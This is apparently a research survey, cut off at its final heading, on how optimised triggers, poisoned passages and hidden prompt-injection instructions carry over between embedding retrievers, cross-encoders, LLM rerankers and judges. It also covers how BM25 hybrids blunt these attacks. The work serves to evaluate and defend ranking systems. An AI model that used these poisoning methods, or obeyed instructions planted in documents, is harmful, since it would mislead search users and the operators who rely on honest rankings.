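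A passage keeps the same vector when it is added to another dataset on the same retriever, so only the queries and the competing documents change. Transfer between datasets is usually harder than it looks on Contriever, where a very long vector can score well even for queries that point in rather different directions. But Ben-Tov and Sharif found it on other retrievers too, especially from the varied queries of MS MARCO to collections on a single subject, such as finance or science.

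Their most realistic test used the MiniLM bi-encoder, which scores by cosine similarity. They optimised ten passages, each beginning with a fixed negative sentence about Harry Potter, on MS MARCO queries about him. They then inserted the passages into the text of the seven novels and asked a chat program 20 new questions. At least one passage was among the top three results for 65% of the questions, compared with 5% for the negative sentence alone.

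*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports that documents optimised on MiniLM for general security texts were never retrieved from a company's 156,777 technical documents, which were indexed with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. Documents optimised on the OpenAI model ranked first or second in all three scenarios. Both the collection and the model had changed in the failed test, but given the other results, the change of model could explain the failure by itself.

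### From whole passages to added phrases

The attacker chooses every token of an optimised passage. When a phrase is added to an existing document, the document's own words also help determine its vector, and a short phrase may not outweigh them. When Zhong and colleagues kept a fixed sentence at the start of each passage, success on Contriever fell from 84% to 12% with one passage and from 98% to 60% with ten. Shortness alone is less of a problem, since 50 passages of ten tokens each succeeded on 64% of queries on Contriever-MS, compared with 81% for passages of 50 tokens.

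A long enough trigger can work almost as well after fixed text as without it. GASLITE's 100 optimised tokens succeeded on 53% of queries after a fixed sentence and 59% without one, averaged over three subjects. GASLITE is therefore the broad attack most similar to adding a phrase to a document, although 100 tokens is longer than many MS MARCO passages. Ben-Tov and Sharif also tried ten-token triggers, one of which was "So wizard tickets ideally ages Radcliffe trilogy typically 194 movies". Several of its words are obviously related to Harry Potter, so some of its effect might carry over to any retriever that recognises the subject.

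The measures of success also differ. A poisoning attack with 50 passages succeeds if any of them reaches the top 20 among millions of documents, whereas an added trigger succeeds if it raises the document at all. The poisoning passages could therefore rise by thousands of places and the transfer rate would still be 0%. The documents in the earlier Qwen3-Embedding test also started among BM25's top 1,000 results, so they were already related to the query.

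The near-zero rates are therefore good evidence that a universal trigger from one bi-encoder will rarely bring an unrelated document to the top on another. They are much weaker evidence about whether a trigger can slightly raise documents that are already relevant. It is unclear whether a short phrase would keep more or less of its success than a whole passage. A short phrase has less influence on the document's vector, but having fewer free tokens may also make it less dependent on peculiarities of the source model, and so more likely to transfer.

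Chang and colleagues' ten-token triggers come closest to answering this for single queries. Tokens found using one text also made many other texts more similar to the query, so an attacker could reuse them on different documents. On most models, tokens optimised for the start of a text still worked more than half the time in other positions, but on OpenAI's model their success rate fell from 80% to almost zero when they started at position 20. A tester who moves a phrase while changing the target model could easily mistake this drop for a failure to transfer.

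## Transfer to LLM rerankers

The embedding models above score each document separately, while an LLM reranker may also compare documents within one prompt. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* distinguishes four modes. In pointwise ranking the model scores one document at a time, in pairwise ranking it picks the more relevant of two, in setwise ranking it picks the best of a small set, and in listwise ranking it orders a whole list, as in RankGPT.

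Pointwise ranking often relies on the model's probabilities for particular words, as monoT5 does, but some commercial services do not provide them. The ranking mode also affects how easily an attacker can manipulate the model. In the same study, instructions hidden in a document generally worked more often in pairwise and setwise ranking than in listwise ranking. These instructions were commands to the model, unlike words such as "tornadoes", but the difference shows that an attack's result in one mode is weak evidence of how it would affect the same model in another.

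### Controls for a listwise test

Listwise rerankers are sensitive to the order in which they receive the candidates. *ResRank* (2026) reports that reversing the BM25 order lowered the average score of its reranker, also called ResRank, by over six points across BEIR, a group of retrieval datasets. One reason is that in most LLMs each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so earlier passages affect how the model reads later ones, but later passages don't affect how it reads earlier ones. *One Pass, Any Order* (2026) identifies the signals that encode each token's position as another cause.

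A document can therefore rise from eighth to fifth just because the list came in a different order. To account for this, Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-Bench*, shuffle each list into ten random orders, use the same ten for the original and the edited document, and take the median rank. Checking that the model favours no position on average is not enough, because Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, found that reducing this average bias does not make the rankings consistent.

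Shuffling the candidates doesn't match normal use, in which a reranker usually receives them in the retriever's order, with the documents an attacker wants to promote near the end. A test of a particular system should include that order as well. If the system uses a sliding window, the test must also use the same window size, step and number of passes. Most of the listwise tests below put about ten items in a single prompt, so they don't measure the effect of windows.

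A listwise model can also omit a document or answer in the wrong format, and researchers count these failures differently. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) points out that passages a reranker fails to name can keep their original order in the output, so an omitted edited document seems not to have moved. Nimase and colleagues place a missing document one rank below the end of the list, so it seems to have fallen. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* excludes invalid outputs. With one hidden instruction, Qwen3-32B gave a valid order for only 3,031 of 4,096 lists and put the edited document first in 1,665, which is 55% of the valid outputs but 41% of all lists. Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, has a listwise success rate of 0% in that study only because it consistently gave invalid answers, even without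 an attack.

An edit can change how often the target is missing from the reranker's answer. On Llama-3.1-8B, Nimase and colleagues found it missing from 3.6% of answers for unedited lists and 6.3% for one kind of rewrite. A tester should therefore report separate rates for unedited and edited lists.

Evaluations need to control the prompt as carefully as the order of the documents. Nimase and colleagues took texts that StealthRank, a gradient-based method, had produced for Llama-3.1-8B, and ranked them on that model with two evaluation scripts. They divided the places gained by the list length minus one, so a move from last to first counts as 1. The average gain was 0.25 with StealthRank's own script and 0.05 with theirs. The scripts differ in prompt format, query wording and the number of document orders, and they did not test which difference mattered.

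### The same edits on retrievers, rerankers and LLM judges

In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin tested the same kinds of edit on five embedding models, four rerankers and two LLM judges. A judge is a language model that grades one passage at a time, here from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). The rerankers were MiniLM and three models built on T5 (RankT5 and two sizes of monoT5). All the models score passages separately, so the study doesn't test listwise reranking.

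For each TREC 2019 and 2020 query, Tamber and Lin put the query into five random passages and five strings of scrambled words. They also put unrelated sentences into relevant passages. The table gives results for seven of the eleven models when the added text comes at the start. For embedding models and rerankers, success means ranking first, and for the judges it means a grade of 3.

| Model | Query three times, random passage | Query three times, scrambled words | One unrelated sentence, relevant passage |
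|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base | 17.5% | 43.5% | 2.5% |
| BGE-large | 12.0% | 38.6% | 8.7% |
| MiniLM | 24.7% | 20.2% | 0.4% |
| monoT5-base | 29.3% | 32.8% | 0.4% |
| monoT5-large | 27.2% | 39.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 0.0% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2% | 0.0% | 22.6% |

Copies of the query are a crude query-specific trigger, and they work on every embedding model and reranker in the study but almost never on the judges. However, the judges' grades are not directly comparable to ranks. Any number of passages can get the top grade of 3, so that grade does not imply first place. A trigger could also raise a judge's relevance estimate too little to change the grade, while the same increase might move the passage past dozens of others in a ranking. The embedding models' ranks are not directly comparable to the rerankers' either, because the embedding models compared each passage with a collection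 of 8.8 million and the rerankers with 100 BM25 candidates.

The last column does not test promotion for the judges, because those passages were already relevant before the edit. GPT-4o's 53.2% shows that it often overlooks unrelated text. For a reranker, the edited passage was a copy of its own top result, and the original apparently stayed in the list, so the copy had to beat the original to rank first. On monoT5-base this happened in 16.7% of trials when the sentence came at the end, so the unrelated text raised the score in those trials. Placement had the opposite effect on GPT-4o, which gave 30.6% of passages the top grade with the sentence at the end.

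GPT-4o is also vulnerable to copies of the query. When Tamber and Lin added one copy to passages that GPT-4o had graded 2, 46.0% rose to 3 and about 6% fell. The prompt reserves grade 3 for passages containing the exact answer, which a copy of the question cannot supply. The same edit moved 71.1% of fifth-placed passages to first on monoT5-large and 54.6% on BGE-large. Without a run using neutral text, it is unclear how many would have risen anyway, but a test on random passages alone would have missed this weakness.

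The judge's prompt also matters. Tamber and Lin added two instructions to it, one of which told GPT-4o not to give a 3 to passages with completely random content. On the 2019 queries, the share of passages with unrelated sentences to which GPT-4o gave a 3 fell from 42.5% to 9.8%, averaged over the positions and numbers of those sentences. The share graded at least 2 fell only from 96.6% to 89.5%.

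Tamber and Lin also checked whether the same passages succeeded on BGE-large, monoT5-large and GPT-4o. With copies of the query or its keywords, many passages succeeded on both BGE-large and monoT5-large, but very few succeeded on GPT-4o. With unrelated sentences, many succeeded on GPT-4o, and a lot of those also succeeded on the other two models. Some passages succeeded on all three models, and others on only one or two.

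The overlap with GPT-4o is weaker evidence of a shared flaw than it seems. The comparison used passages that GPT-4o itself had written to answer the query, with the sentences inserted. When one sentence was placed at the start, GPT-4o gave 93% to 100% of these passages the top grade, depending on their length, so almost any passage that ranked first on another model would have counted as a shared success.

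### Text optimised on an open LLM

Nobody had optimised the text in those tests. Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, used white-box access to LLMs to search for short additions to product descriptions. Their method, called RAF, looks for text that both promotes the product and reads naturally. To test transfer, they optimised 30-token additions on Llama-3.1-8B and tried them on four other listwise rankers, with the products in random order. These are the average ranks for the cameras in their data, a catalogue of ten, with StealthRank for comparison:

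| Ranker | StealthRank | RAF |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (source) | 5.20 | 3.37 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.78 | 3.49 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 6.71 | 3.92 |
| Vicuna-7B | 5.26 | 3.32 |
| GPT-5.1 | 5.95 | 5.76 |

If each of ten products is the target in turn, the average rank without any edit is 5.5. RAF improves on that average by 2.13 places on Llama, and the same text produces 94% of that gain on Mistral, 74% on DeepSeek and 102% on Vicuna.

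Xing and colleagues also ran the search directly on these three models, which provides a baseline for the transfer results. Text made for Mistral reached an average rank of 2.54, clearly better than the 3.49 for transferred text. Direct search did hardly better than transfer on DeepSeek, with an average rank of 3.82, and worse than transfer on Vicuna, with 4.03.

On GPT-5.1, the average rank of 5.76 is slightly worse than the calculated baseline of 5.5. Xing and colleagues describe this as partial effectiveness, but there is no promotion over that baseline, and they give no measured result for unedited descriptions on GPT-5.1. The text may not have lowered the products' ranking either. Omitted products seem to count as eleventh, since one example in the paper has a camera at rank 11. If GPT-5.1 left out the target in about 5% of its answers, that alone would raise the average from 5.5 to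 5.76. With only ten cameras, a small effect in either direction is possible.

Xing and colleagues attribute the transfer between open models to the natural wording. Their control for length was text optimised only for readability, which left products at an average rank of 5.81 on Llama, compared with 3.69 for the full method across all three product categories. But the content of the text could matter as much as its fluency. The text added for one book claimed that it had won the Pulitzer Prize for Fiction. If true, that would be a good reason to rank the book higher, so the claim could work on many models without their sharing a flaw. The search also produced nearly the same phrases for different coffee machines, such as "stainless steel body", which makes some additions close to universal triggers for a type of product.

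### A new prompt on the same model

Nimase and colleagues ran RAF's released code on Llama-3.1-8B, then ranked the edited products on the same model with a prompt that the search had not used. The gain was 0.02 on the three catalogues from the original study. Xing and colleagues' average rank of 3.69 corresponds to about 0.20 on this scale, so changing the prompt may have reduced the gain far more than changing from one open model to another. The comparison is imperfect because the texts were new and the search settings differed slightly. Inexperience with the method is unlikely to explain the difference, since the two studies share an author.

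The benchmark covers 729 products and documents in five datasets. These are the average gains for some of its methods, with the datasets weighted equally:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4o-mini | BGE cross-encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAF | 0.026 | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.046 |
| StealthRank | 0.031 | 0.005 | 0.031 | 0.034 | 0.115 |
| TAP | 0.179 | 0.187 | 0.160 | 0.096 | 0.129 |
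| Content Improvement | 0.125 | 0.279 | 0.104 | 0.082 | 0.122 |
| Quotes | 0.105 | 0.177 | 0.143 | 0.071 | −0.103 |

In TAP, a language model writes persuasive product copy and revises it based on the rank that Llama gives the product. The text keeps 89% of its gain when Qwen ranks the products, all of it with Mistral and 54% with GPT-4o-mini. In the last two methods, GPT-4o-mini rewrites the whole description without using any ranker's output.

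These results don't establish that fluent text transfers and optimised tokens do not, because the methods differ in other ways. TAP saw the ranking prompt during its search, and that prompt stayed the same on every LLM, while RAF and StealthRank had never seen it. A gradient search on the actual ranking prompt would settle whether the prompt is the cause, but Nimase and colleagues did not run one. Rewriting a whole description also allows many more changes than adding 30 tokens. In *Humanity's Last Choice*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers who compare methods with different editing permissions can mistake greater freedom for a better search. RAF's low average also includes a gain of 0.18 on the largest dataset and losses on two others.

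The cross-encoder and the LLMs respond to different edits. Adding quotations raises products in the rankings of all four LLMs but lowers them in the cross-encoder's, while StealthRank's additions have a much larger effect on the cross-encoder than on any LLM. Across 15 methods and variants, the rank correlation of the gains is 0.84 to 0.94 between pairs of LLMs, but only 0.17 to 0.59 between an LLM and the cross-encoder. The edit that works best on a cross-encoder could therefore easily be the wrong choice for an LLM.

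Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, also found that optimised text can fail even when the target is the source model. They optimised text with RAF, StealthRank and a third gradient method on Qwen3-8B, then used the same model as a listwise reranker with a RankGPT prompt. With the candidate list held fixed, products that had ranked tenth of ten rose to an average rank of only 9.2 to 9.4. Even that small rise may be noise, because products in last place can only move up. Text that a language model had written and revised brought them to between 3.9 and 4.6. All three gradient methods come from work on prompts that ask for product recommendations, so the change of task may again explain much of the failure.

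### From small rankers and open models to commercial LLMs

Most of this evidence concerns text optimised on one LLM and tried on another. Triggers from small rankers have been tested much less on LLMs. Brittle-BERT's tokens kept less than a tenth of their top-ten success on the open model RankZephyr. None of the studies above tried such tokens, or the words that Parry and colleagues took from monoT5's prompt, on a commercial LLM. GPT-5.1's resistance to text from Llama is only indirect evidence about these triggers, but it gives little reason to expect them to work.

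Commercial models respond to persuasive text. *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) tested models including Gemini 2.5 and found that fluent reviews and reasoning succeeded far more often than optimised strings. Yin and colleagues place review and reasoning attacks among the methods that revise text using the target system's own answers. These attacks may therefore succeed so often because the text was revised against the commercial model itself, not because it transferred from another model.

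Outside ranking, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) found that strings optimised on a small Qwen model partly transferred to larger Qwen models but succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) tests the newest commercial models in these studies, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Attacks on generative search succeeded about 4% to 8% of the time on these two models with a defence in place, so the rates do not show how vulnerable the models are without one. The study's transfer table shows how well a defence built from one model's experience protects another model, not whether a trigger found on one works on the other.

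## What happens when BM25 is part of the pipeline

Most of the LLM rerankers above received a list that already contained the edited document. When a hybrid pipeline uses BM25 as a first stage, the document must score high enough on BM25 to be among the candidates that a neural ranker reorders. After that, its BM25 score usually stops mattering. Other systems run BM25 alongside a neural ranker and merge the two rankings, so a low BM25 score still hurts the document's final rank.

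### What added words do to a BM25 score

Suppose a passage has 50 words, the average for its collection, and contains each query word once. With $k_1=1.2$ and $b=0.75$, each query word contributes 0.455 times its rarity weight. Adding five words that match nothing in the query lengthens the passage to 55 words, and the contribution becomes

$$\frac{1}{1.2\left(0.25+0.75\cdot\frac{55}{50}\right)+1}=\frac{1}{2.29}=0.437$$

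The passage's BM25 score falls by about 4%. A single added word would lower it by 0.8%.

Such a small loss can still lower a passage by many places, because scores far down a long list are close together. Parry and colleagues ran BM25 on the same edited passages they had tested on neural rankers. One added word lowered a passage by an average of 22.0 places on the 2019 queries and 22.7 on the 2020 queries. Phrases that added two words, such as "relevant: true", lowered it by 41.1 and 42.9 places. No passage rose in either year. Moving the words elsewhere in the passage would not have helped, since BM25 ignores word order.

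The software ignores "information:" and "related" because they are on its list of stop words (very common words), so they lower a document by only the 2.4 places it loses in the tie-break. "information: bar" lowers it by 22.0 places, the same as "bar" alone.

On monoT5, "information:" works almost as well as "relevant:". If BM25 chooses the candidates, "information:" may be the better trigger because it carries no length penalty at that stage. The penalty depends on the stop-word list, which may differ between search engines, so a tester has to check the one in use.

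BM25 resists these words but still ranked worse than monoT5 in the worst case that Parry and colleagues constructed for 2019. The share of relevant passages in BM25's top ten stayed at 0.60, compared with 0.74 for monoT5 under attack.

### Paraphrases and summaries

Parry and colleagues also had two language models, Alpaca and ChatGPT, rewrite passages without seeing the query. The models either paraphrased the passage or wrote a one-sentence summary to go in front of it, and their instructions were to work in words such as "relevant" or "true". These are the mean rank changes for 2019, with success rates in brackets:

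| Edit | BM25 | monoT5 | Electra | TAS-B | ColBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, Alpaca | −14.9 (20%) | +2.4 (51%) | +4.1 (55%) | +0.4 (48%) | +1.3 (45%) |
| Paraphrase, ChatGPT | −27.1 (9%) | +3.0 (56%) | +2.6 (55%) | +1.3 (52%) | +1.3 (50%) |
| Summary, Alpaca | +3.9 (56%) | +2.9 (53%) | +4.0 (54%) | +1.7 (48%) | 0.0 (40%) |
| Summary, ChatGPT | +3.0 (55%) | +1.9 (50%) | +3.0 (54%) | +0.1 (45%) | −2.0 (35%) |

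A paraphrase can replace words that a passage shares with the query, and BM25 doesn't count synonyms as matches. Adding a summary leaves the passage intact and repeats some of its main words. If a 15-word summary repeats every query word once, it raises the BM25 score of the 50-word passage above by 27%, despite the extra length. If it repeats none of them, the score falls by 11%.

Summaries produced small gains, but they were the only kind of edit in the study that raised passages on BM25 and both cross-encoders. The rewrites seem to cover only the top 100 passages for each query, so these rank changes are not directly comparable with the 22-place drop from adding one word, which was measured in a list of 1,000.

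### The first-stage cut-off

A drop in BM25 rank matters at the first stage only if it takes the document past the cut-off. If the cut-off is 1,000 candidates, a passage that falls from rank 500 to 522 still reaches the neural ranker, but one that falls from 990 to 1,012 does not. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SentAttack*, argue that attack studies often assume unrealistically long lists of 100 or 1,000 candidates. They put the usual number at 5 to 10 in retrieval-augmented generation, where a language model answers questions from retrieved documents. Systems with a separate reranker often retrieve more than that, so the right cut-off for a test is the one used by the system being tested.

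In one of their examples, they added a dictionary entry for "linger" to a page about the acronym GRIP. The page rose from rank 1,025 to rank 2 on a dense retriever for the query "hillsborough community college president". Neither the page nor the entry contains any word of the query, so a BM25 first stage would never select the edited page.

Many of the transfer results for cross-encoders leave out the BM25 step. Parry and colleagues reranked a fixed list of candidates, as did Bigdeli and colleagues in their 2026 study, and neither checked whether BM25 would still have selected the edited text. A fixed list overstates a trigger's effect if the trigger's words push documents below BM25's cut-off. It can also understate the effect, because query words in the trigger might bring in documents that were not on the list.

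Yin and colleagues measured the difference for product search. They put each edited product back into the collection, rebuilt the index and retrieved ten candidates with either BM25 or a dense retriever, BGE-large. Qwen3-8B then reranked the candidates. The table covers products that the reranker ranked tenth before the edit, with 200 queries for each retriever. The last two columns are for BM25.

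| Edit | Still retrieved by BM25 | Still retrieved by BGE-large | In reranker's top five, fixed list | In reranker's top five, rebuilt index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction to the model | 50.5% | 68.0% | 65.0% | 15.5% |
| LLM-written reasoning | 91.0% | 98.5% | 60.0% | 62.5% |
| TAP | 89.5% | 87.0% | 59.5% | 40.5% |
| StealthRank | 74.0% | 79.5% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| RAF | 78.0% | 75.5% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
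| Average of all seven methods | 77.0% | 82.8% | 37.1% | 26.8% |

The fixed instruction is the edit most like a universal trigger, since its wording does not depend on the query or the product. It looked like the strongest of the seven attacks on the fixed list, where 65.0% of the products carrying it reached the top five. With BM25 in the pipeline, only 15.5% did. BM25 dropped about half of these products, but that explains only part of the fall. If the other half had kept their success rate from the fixed list, about 33% of all the products would have reached the top five. BM25 also determines where the products that it keeps appear in the reranker's prompt, which may account for some of the remaining difference.

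LLM-written reasoning did slightly better after retrieval than on the fixed list. The template for this reasoning leads the LLM to repeat the query several times, which helps the product with BM25 and even more with the dense retriever.

The dense retriever also removed many edited products, and on the 55 queries common to both tests, the choice of retriever usually made little difference. The losses therefore come largely from the first stage keeping only ten products, whichever retriever is used. A first stage that kept 1,000 would probably lose far fewer.

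### Merging BM25 with a neural ranking

The usual way to merge rankings without comparing their scores is reciprocal rank fusion. It adds up a small amount for each list in which a document appears:

$$\mathrm{RRF}(d)=\sum_i\frac{1}{60+r_i(d)}$$

Here $r_i(d)$ is the document's rank in list $i$, and 60 is the usual constant. Suppose a document starts at rank 80 in both lists. A trigger lifts it to rank 5 in the neural list, but the extra words lower it to rank 120 in the BM25 list.

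| Document | Neural rank | BM25 rank | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 80 | 80 | 0.0143 |
| After the edit | 5 | 120 | 0.0209 |
| If BM25 had ignored the trigger | 5 | 80 | 0.0225 |
| Unedited competitor | 10 | 10 | 0.0286 |

The edited document still scores well below a competitor ranked tenth by both BM25 and the neural ranker, and about the same as one ranked 35th by both. The 40 places it lost on BM25 cancel only about a fifth of its gain from the neural ranker. It scores low mainly because its BM25 rank was already poor and the trigger didn't improve it.

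A document that ranks first in the neural list and is missing from the BM25 list gets a combined score of 1/61, or 0.0164. That is slightly less than the score of a document ranked 61st in both. How much this protects the pipeline depends on how many documents rank well in both lists. If the lists had no documents in common, a document ranked first in either one would tie for first overall.

Other systems rescale both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1 and take a weighted average, $\alpha v+(1-\alpha)b$, where $v$ is the neural score and $b$ is the BM25 score. A document with the highest neural score and no query words then gets $\alpha$. It ranks above a document that scores 0.6 on both when $\alpha=0.7$, but below it when $\alpha=0.5$.

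Taking each document's highest raw score would give much less protection than reciprocal rank fusion. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for AI agents' memory operations, includes a small simulation in which an attacker controls one of three sources. When the highest raw score decided the ranking, the attacker's items could take four of the top five places and halve recall. Under reciprocal rank fusion, first place in the attacker's list counted only about half as much as agreement between the other two sources.

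### Hybrid retrieval under attack

*Semantic Chameleon* reports the best result for hybrid retrieval. Each of its 50 attacks added two documents to a collection of 67,941 security questions and answers, and an attack succeeded if both reached the top five for the target query. When the documents were optimised only for vector similarity, 38% of attacks succeeded on the dense retriever. None succeeded when BM25 was added to the score, at any of the three weights tested (0.3, 0.5 and 0.7).

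This measure probably makes BM25 look more effective than it would be against a single promoted document. On the dense retriever alone, at least one of the two documents reached the top five in 72% of attacks. The paper doesn't report this figure for the hybrid system, so single documents may still have reached the top five there.

The defence failed when the attack also optimised the documents for query words, with both documents reaching the top five in all 25 trials at every weight. The paper reports a success rate of 20% to 44%, but that counts only trials in which the documents also stayed out of the results for harmless queries, which someone who only wants to promote a page does not need. The test used a sample of 2,000 documents, so the attack had much less competition than in the first experiment.

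This result is hard to reconcile with another experiment in the paper, in which inserting keywords, up to 15% of a document's tokens, never got both documents retrieved. Some of the keywords did not come from the query, and the collection may have been larger, but the paper doesn't establish whether either explains the difference.

Hybrid retrieval did not block the documents when the collection was a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles either. Documents optimised only for vector similarity succeeded in all 25 trials, with or without BM25. Few of the articles are likely to be about computer security, so even a poor keyword match may have been enough.

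Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, found a much smaller benefit from adding BM25 on questions from Natural Questions. Qian made each poisoned passage by taking the dense retriever's top result for a question, editing it to keep it close to the question's vector, and adding a sentence with a false answer. The passage reached the top ten for 84.6% of questions with the dense retriever alone and 79.2% with BM25 added. Adding a MiniLM cross-encoder after the dense retriever instead lowered the rate to 73.2%, and using all three lowered it to 67.3%. When Qian also optimised the passages for the cross-encoder and for word overlap with the question, the rate against all three rose to 71.6%.

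BM25 may have made so little difference because a passage that starts as the best match for a question probably contains many of the question's words. This overlap could also help explain why the same passages reached the top ten 57% to 73% of the time on five retrievers, including ColBERTv2, that Qian had not optimised them for.

### Triggers that contain query words

BM25 can help the attacker if the trigger contains query words. If someone adds an eight-word query to an unrelated 50-word passage that contains none of its words, each query word contributes 0.427 times its rarity weight. The passage then gets 94% of the BM25 score of an average-length passage that uses each word once. In the fusion example, a trigger that moved the document to rank 5 in both rankings would give it a fused score of 0.0308, more than the competitor's 0.0286.

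Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, tested this directly on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and NFCorpus, a set of medical queries. They inserted new documents consisting of the query and some unrelated text. Their hybrid system used reciprocal rank fusion with a constant of 60 to combine BM25 with latent semantic analysis, an older way of turning texts into vectors. With five inserted documents per query, these are the shares of queries for which at least one reached the top ten:

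| Retriever | SciFact | NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 100% | 87.6% |
| Latent semantic analysis | 100% | 82.4% |
| Hybrid of the two | 100% | 91.0% |
| BGE-small (dense) | 100% | 98.8% |

A single inserted document was nearly as effective on the hybrid system, with rates of 100% and 88.9%. On NFCorpus, the hybrid was easier to attack than either of its parts because the same words helped the attack on both.

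An attacker can succeed with only part of the query. Sung and colleagues took 162 SciFact queries with at least eight usable words each and put only two of those words, chosen at random, in the inserted documents. At least one of the five documents reached the hybrid's top ten for 39.5% of the queries. With four words, the rate was 89.5%. These were new documents written around the query, so adding the same words to a long existing page would probably have less effect.

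BM25 is therefore a much better defence against universal triggers than against query-specific ones, although a universal trigger aimed at one subject could include a word that most queries on that subject share. Bigdeli and colleagues added sentences full of query words to documents, and BM25 might also rank many of those documents higher, but their study does not test this.

Filtering out documents that match the query too closely can remove attack documents, but it also lowers ranking quality. Sung and colleagues rejected documents containing at least 95% of the query's words, weighted by rarity, which removed every document built around the full query. On unattacked SciFact data, ranking quality fell only from 0.465 to 0.440 on nDCG, a measure that gives more credit for relevant documents near the top. On NFCorpus, where queries have an average of about 2.5 usable words, it fell from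 0.267 to 0.134, because many of the documents that contain every query word are relevant.

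## How to find out why a trigger carries over or fails

Query words help a trigger on both BM25 and neural rankers, so a phrase full of them can promote a document on two rankers that share no flaw. The success rate on the target ranker doesn't show whether this happened, but a tester can find out by making small changes to the trigger and measuring each version on both rankers.

### Five changes to the trigger

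Each version needs the same queries, documents and random-text control as the original. These are the results to look for:

| Change | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Replace query words and their synonyms | Promotion disappears on both rankers | Both rankers match words with the query |
| | It disappears only on the target | Matching carried over, but the source also has a weakness of its own |
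| | It remains on both | Something else in common, such as training data, a teacher or a backbone |
| Shuffle the words | Promotion remains on both | Individual words, not the phrase |
| Move the trigger | A failed trigger starts to work on the target | The position was wrong for that ranker |
| Paraphrase it | Promotion remains on both | The meaning, which may include real relevance |
| | It disappears on both | The exact words or tokens |
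| Make it split into different tokens | A failed trigger starts to work on the target | The tokeniser |

The order of the tests matters because query words in the trigger affect how to interpret the later results. For example, a paraphrase that drops a query word changes both the trigger's wording and its match with the query.

### Removing query words

The tester should replace query words in the trigger, and words related to them, with random words of similar length, because deleting them would also shorten the trigger. Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, studied the MiniLM cross-encoder that many of the attacks above targeted. They appended either the query word "Quebec" or the related word "Toronto" to documents such as "Quebec is a small city in Canada".

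They then tested MiniLM's attention heads, the parts of the network that pass information between tokens. They copied one head's output at a time from the run with the extra word into the run without it, and measured how much the score changed. The same four heads had the largest direct effect for exact matches and related words. MiniLM therefore treats a related word much like an exact match, so removing "Quebec" but leaving "Toronto" doesn't remove the match.

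Even a list of related words can miss some matches. For the query "what type of eruption does pavolf have", Liu and colleagues moved a passage about the French and Indian War from rank 998 to 65 on MiniLM by adding "is known as torvolf". The trigger and the query share no whole word, but "torvolf" and "pavolf" probably share fragments once MiniLM splits them into tokens.

A simpler check is to take a trigger made for one query and add it to documents for unrelated queries. If it still promotes them, its match with the original query can't be the reason.

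Lu and colleagues also traced where the matching happens in MiniLM. Thirteen attention heads, mostly in the early and middle layers, compare query tokens with document tokens, and most respond less to each further repetition, as BM25 does. The model's token vectors also store roughly how rare each word is. When the thirteen heads' outputs were replaced with their averages, the mean score of documents with an extra query word fell from 5.1 to −4.4. This is causal evidence that MiniLM depends on matching, but it covers only one model.

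A linear formula built from these heads and the stored rarity values had a median correlation of 0.84 with MiniLM's scores, compared with 0.46 for BM25. The formula therefore accounts for about 70% of the variation in MiniLM's scores. Nothing in it obviously explains why "tornadoes" would promote a document for an unrelated query. If such a word does promote documents in MiniLM, it may do so through the part of the score that the formula leaves out.

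Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026), in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, found that in MiniLM and two sizes of monoBERT, some attention heads in the early and middle layers match identical tokens, and some in the last layers match words with similar meanings in context. But the rankers turn these matches into scores differently. MiniLM seems to rely on signs that a document is not relevant, while the monoBERT models rely on signs that it is. A trigger that works by hiding signs of irrelevance might therefore promote documents on MiniLM and fail on monoBERT, although the paper did not test triggers.

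### One related word on BERT and monoT5

Karmakar and colleagues tested something close to pure query matching. For each query, they averaged the vectors of its words and took the word whose vector was closest to that average. They call this word the *query center*, and it can be a query word or a related one. The vectors came from GloVe, an older set of word vectors, and were adjusted to separate synonyms from antonyms. The choice didn't depend on either ranker, so BERT and monoT5 received the same word.

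They added the word at the start of the passage, substituted it for the most similar word there, or inserted it at the best of 20 places. They picked the 20 places separately for each ranker, using its gradients, and kept the one that raised the score most. These are the success rates:

| Placement | BERT, 2019 | monoT5, 2019 | BERT, 2020 | monoT5, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the passage | 56.6% | 57.5% | 44.2% | 50.2% |
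| In place of the most similar word | 38.1% | 53.8% | 30.9% | 45.5% |
| Best of 20 places | 91.0% | 65.2% | 87.1% | 59.5% |

Only the first two rows show the same edit on both rankers. With the word at the start, the rates are close, as expected if both rankers reward matching. But the word wasn't derived from either ranker, so this isn't strictly a test of transfer. The study also has no random-word control and doesn't report whether the same passages rose on both rankers.

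Choosing the word's place separately for each ranker added 34 and 43 points on BERT but only 8 and 9 on monoT5. Twenty attempts would help almost any word, so some of the gain comes from keeping the best one. Still, most of the difference between the rankers in the last row comes from where the word was placed, and someone who saw only that row could wrongly conclude that the word itself works much better on BERT.

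### Order, position and paraphrase

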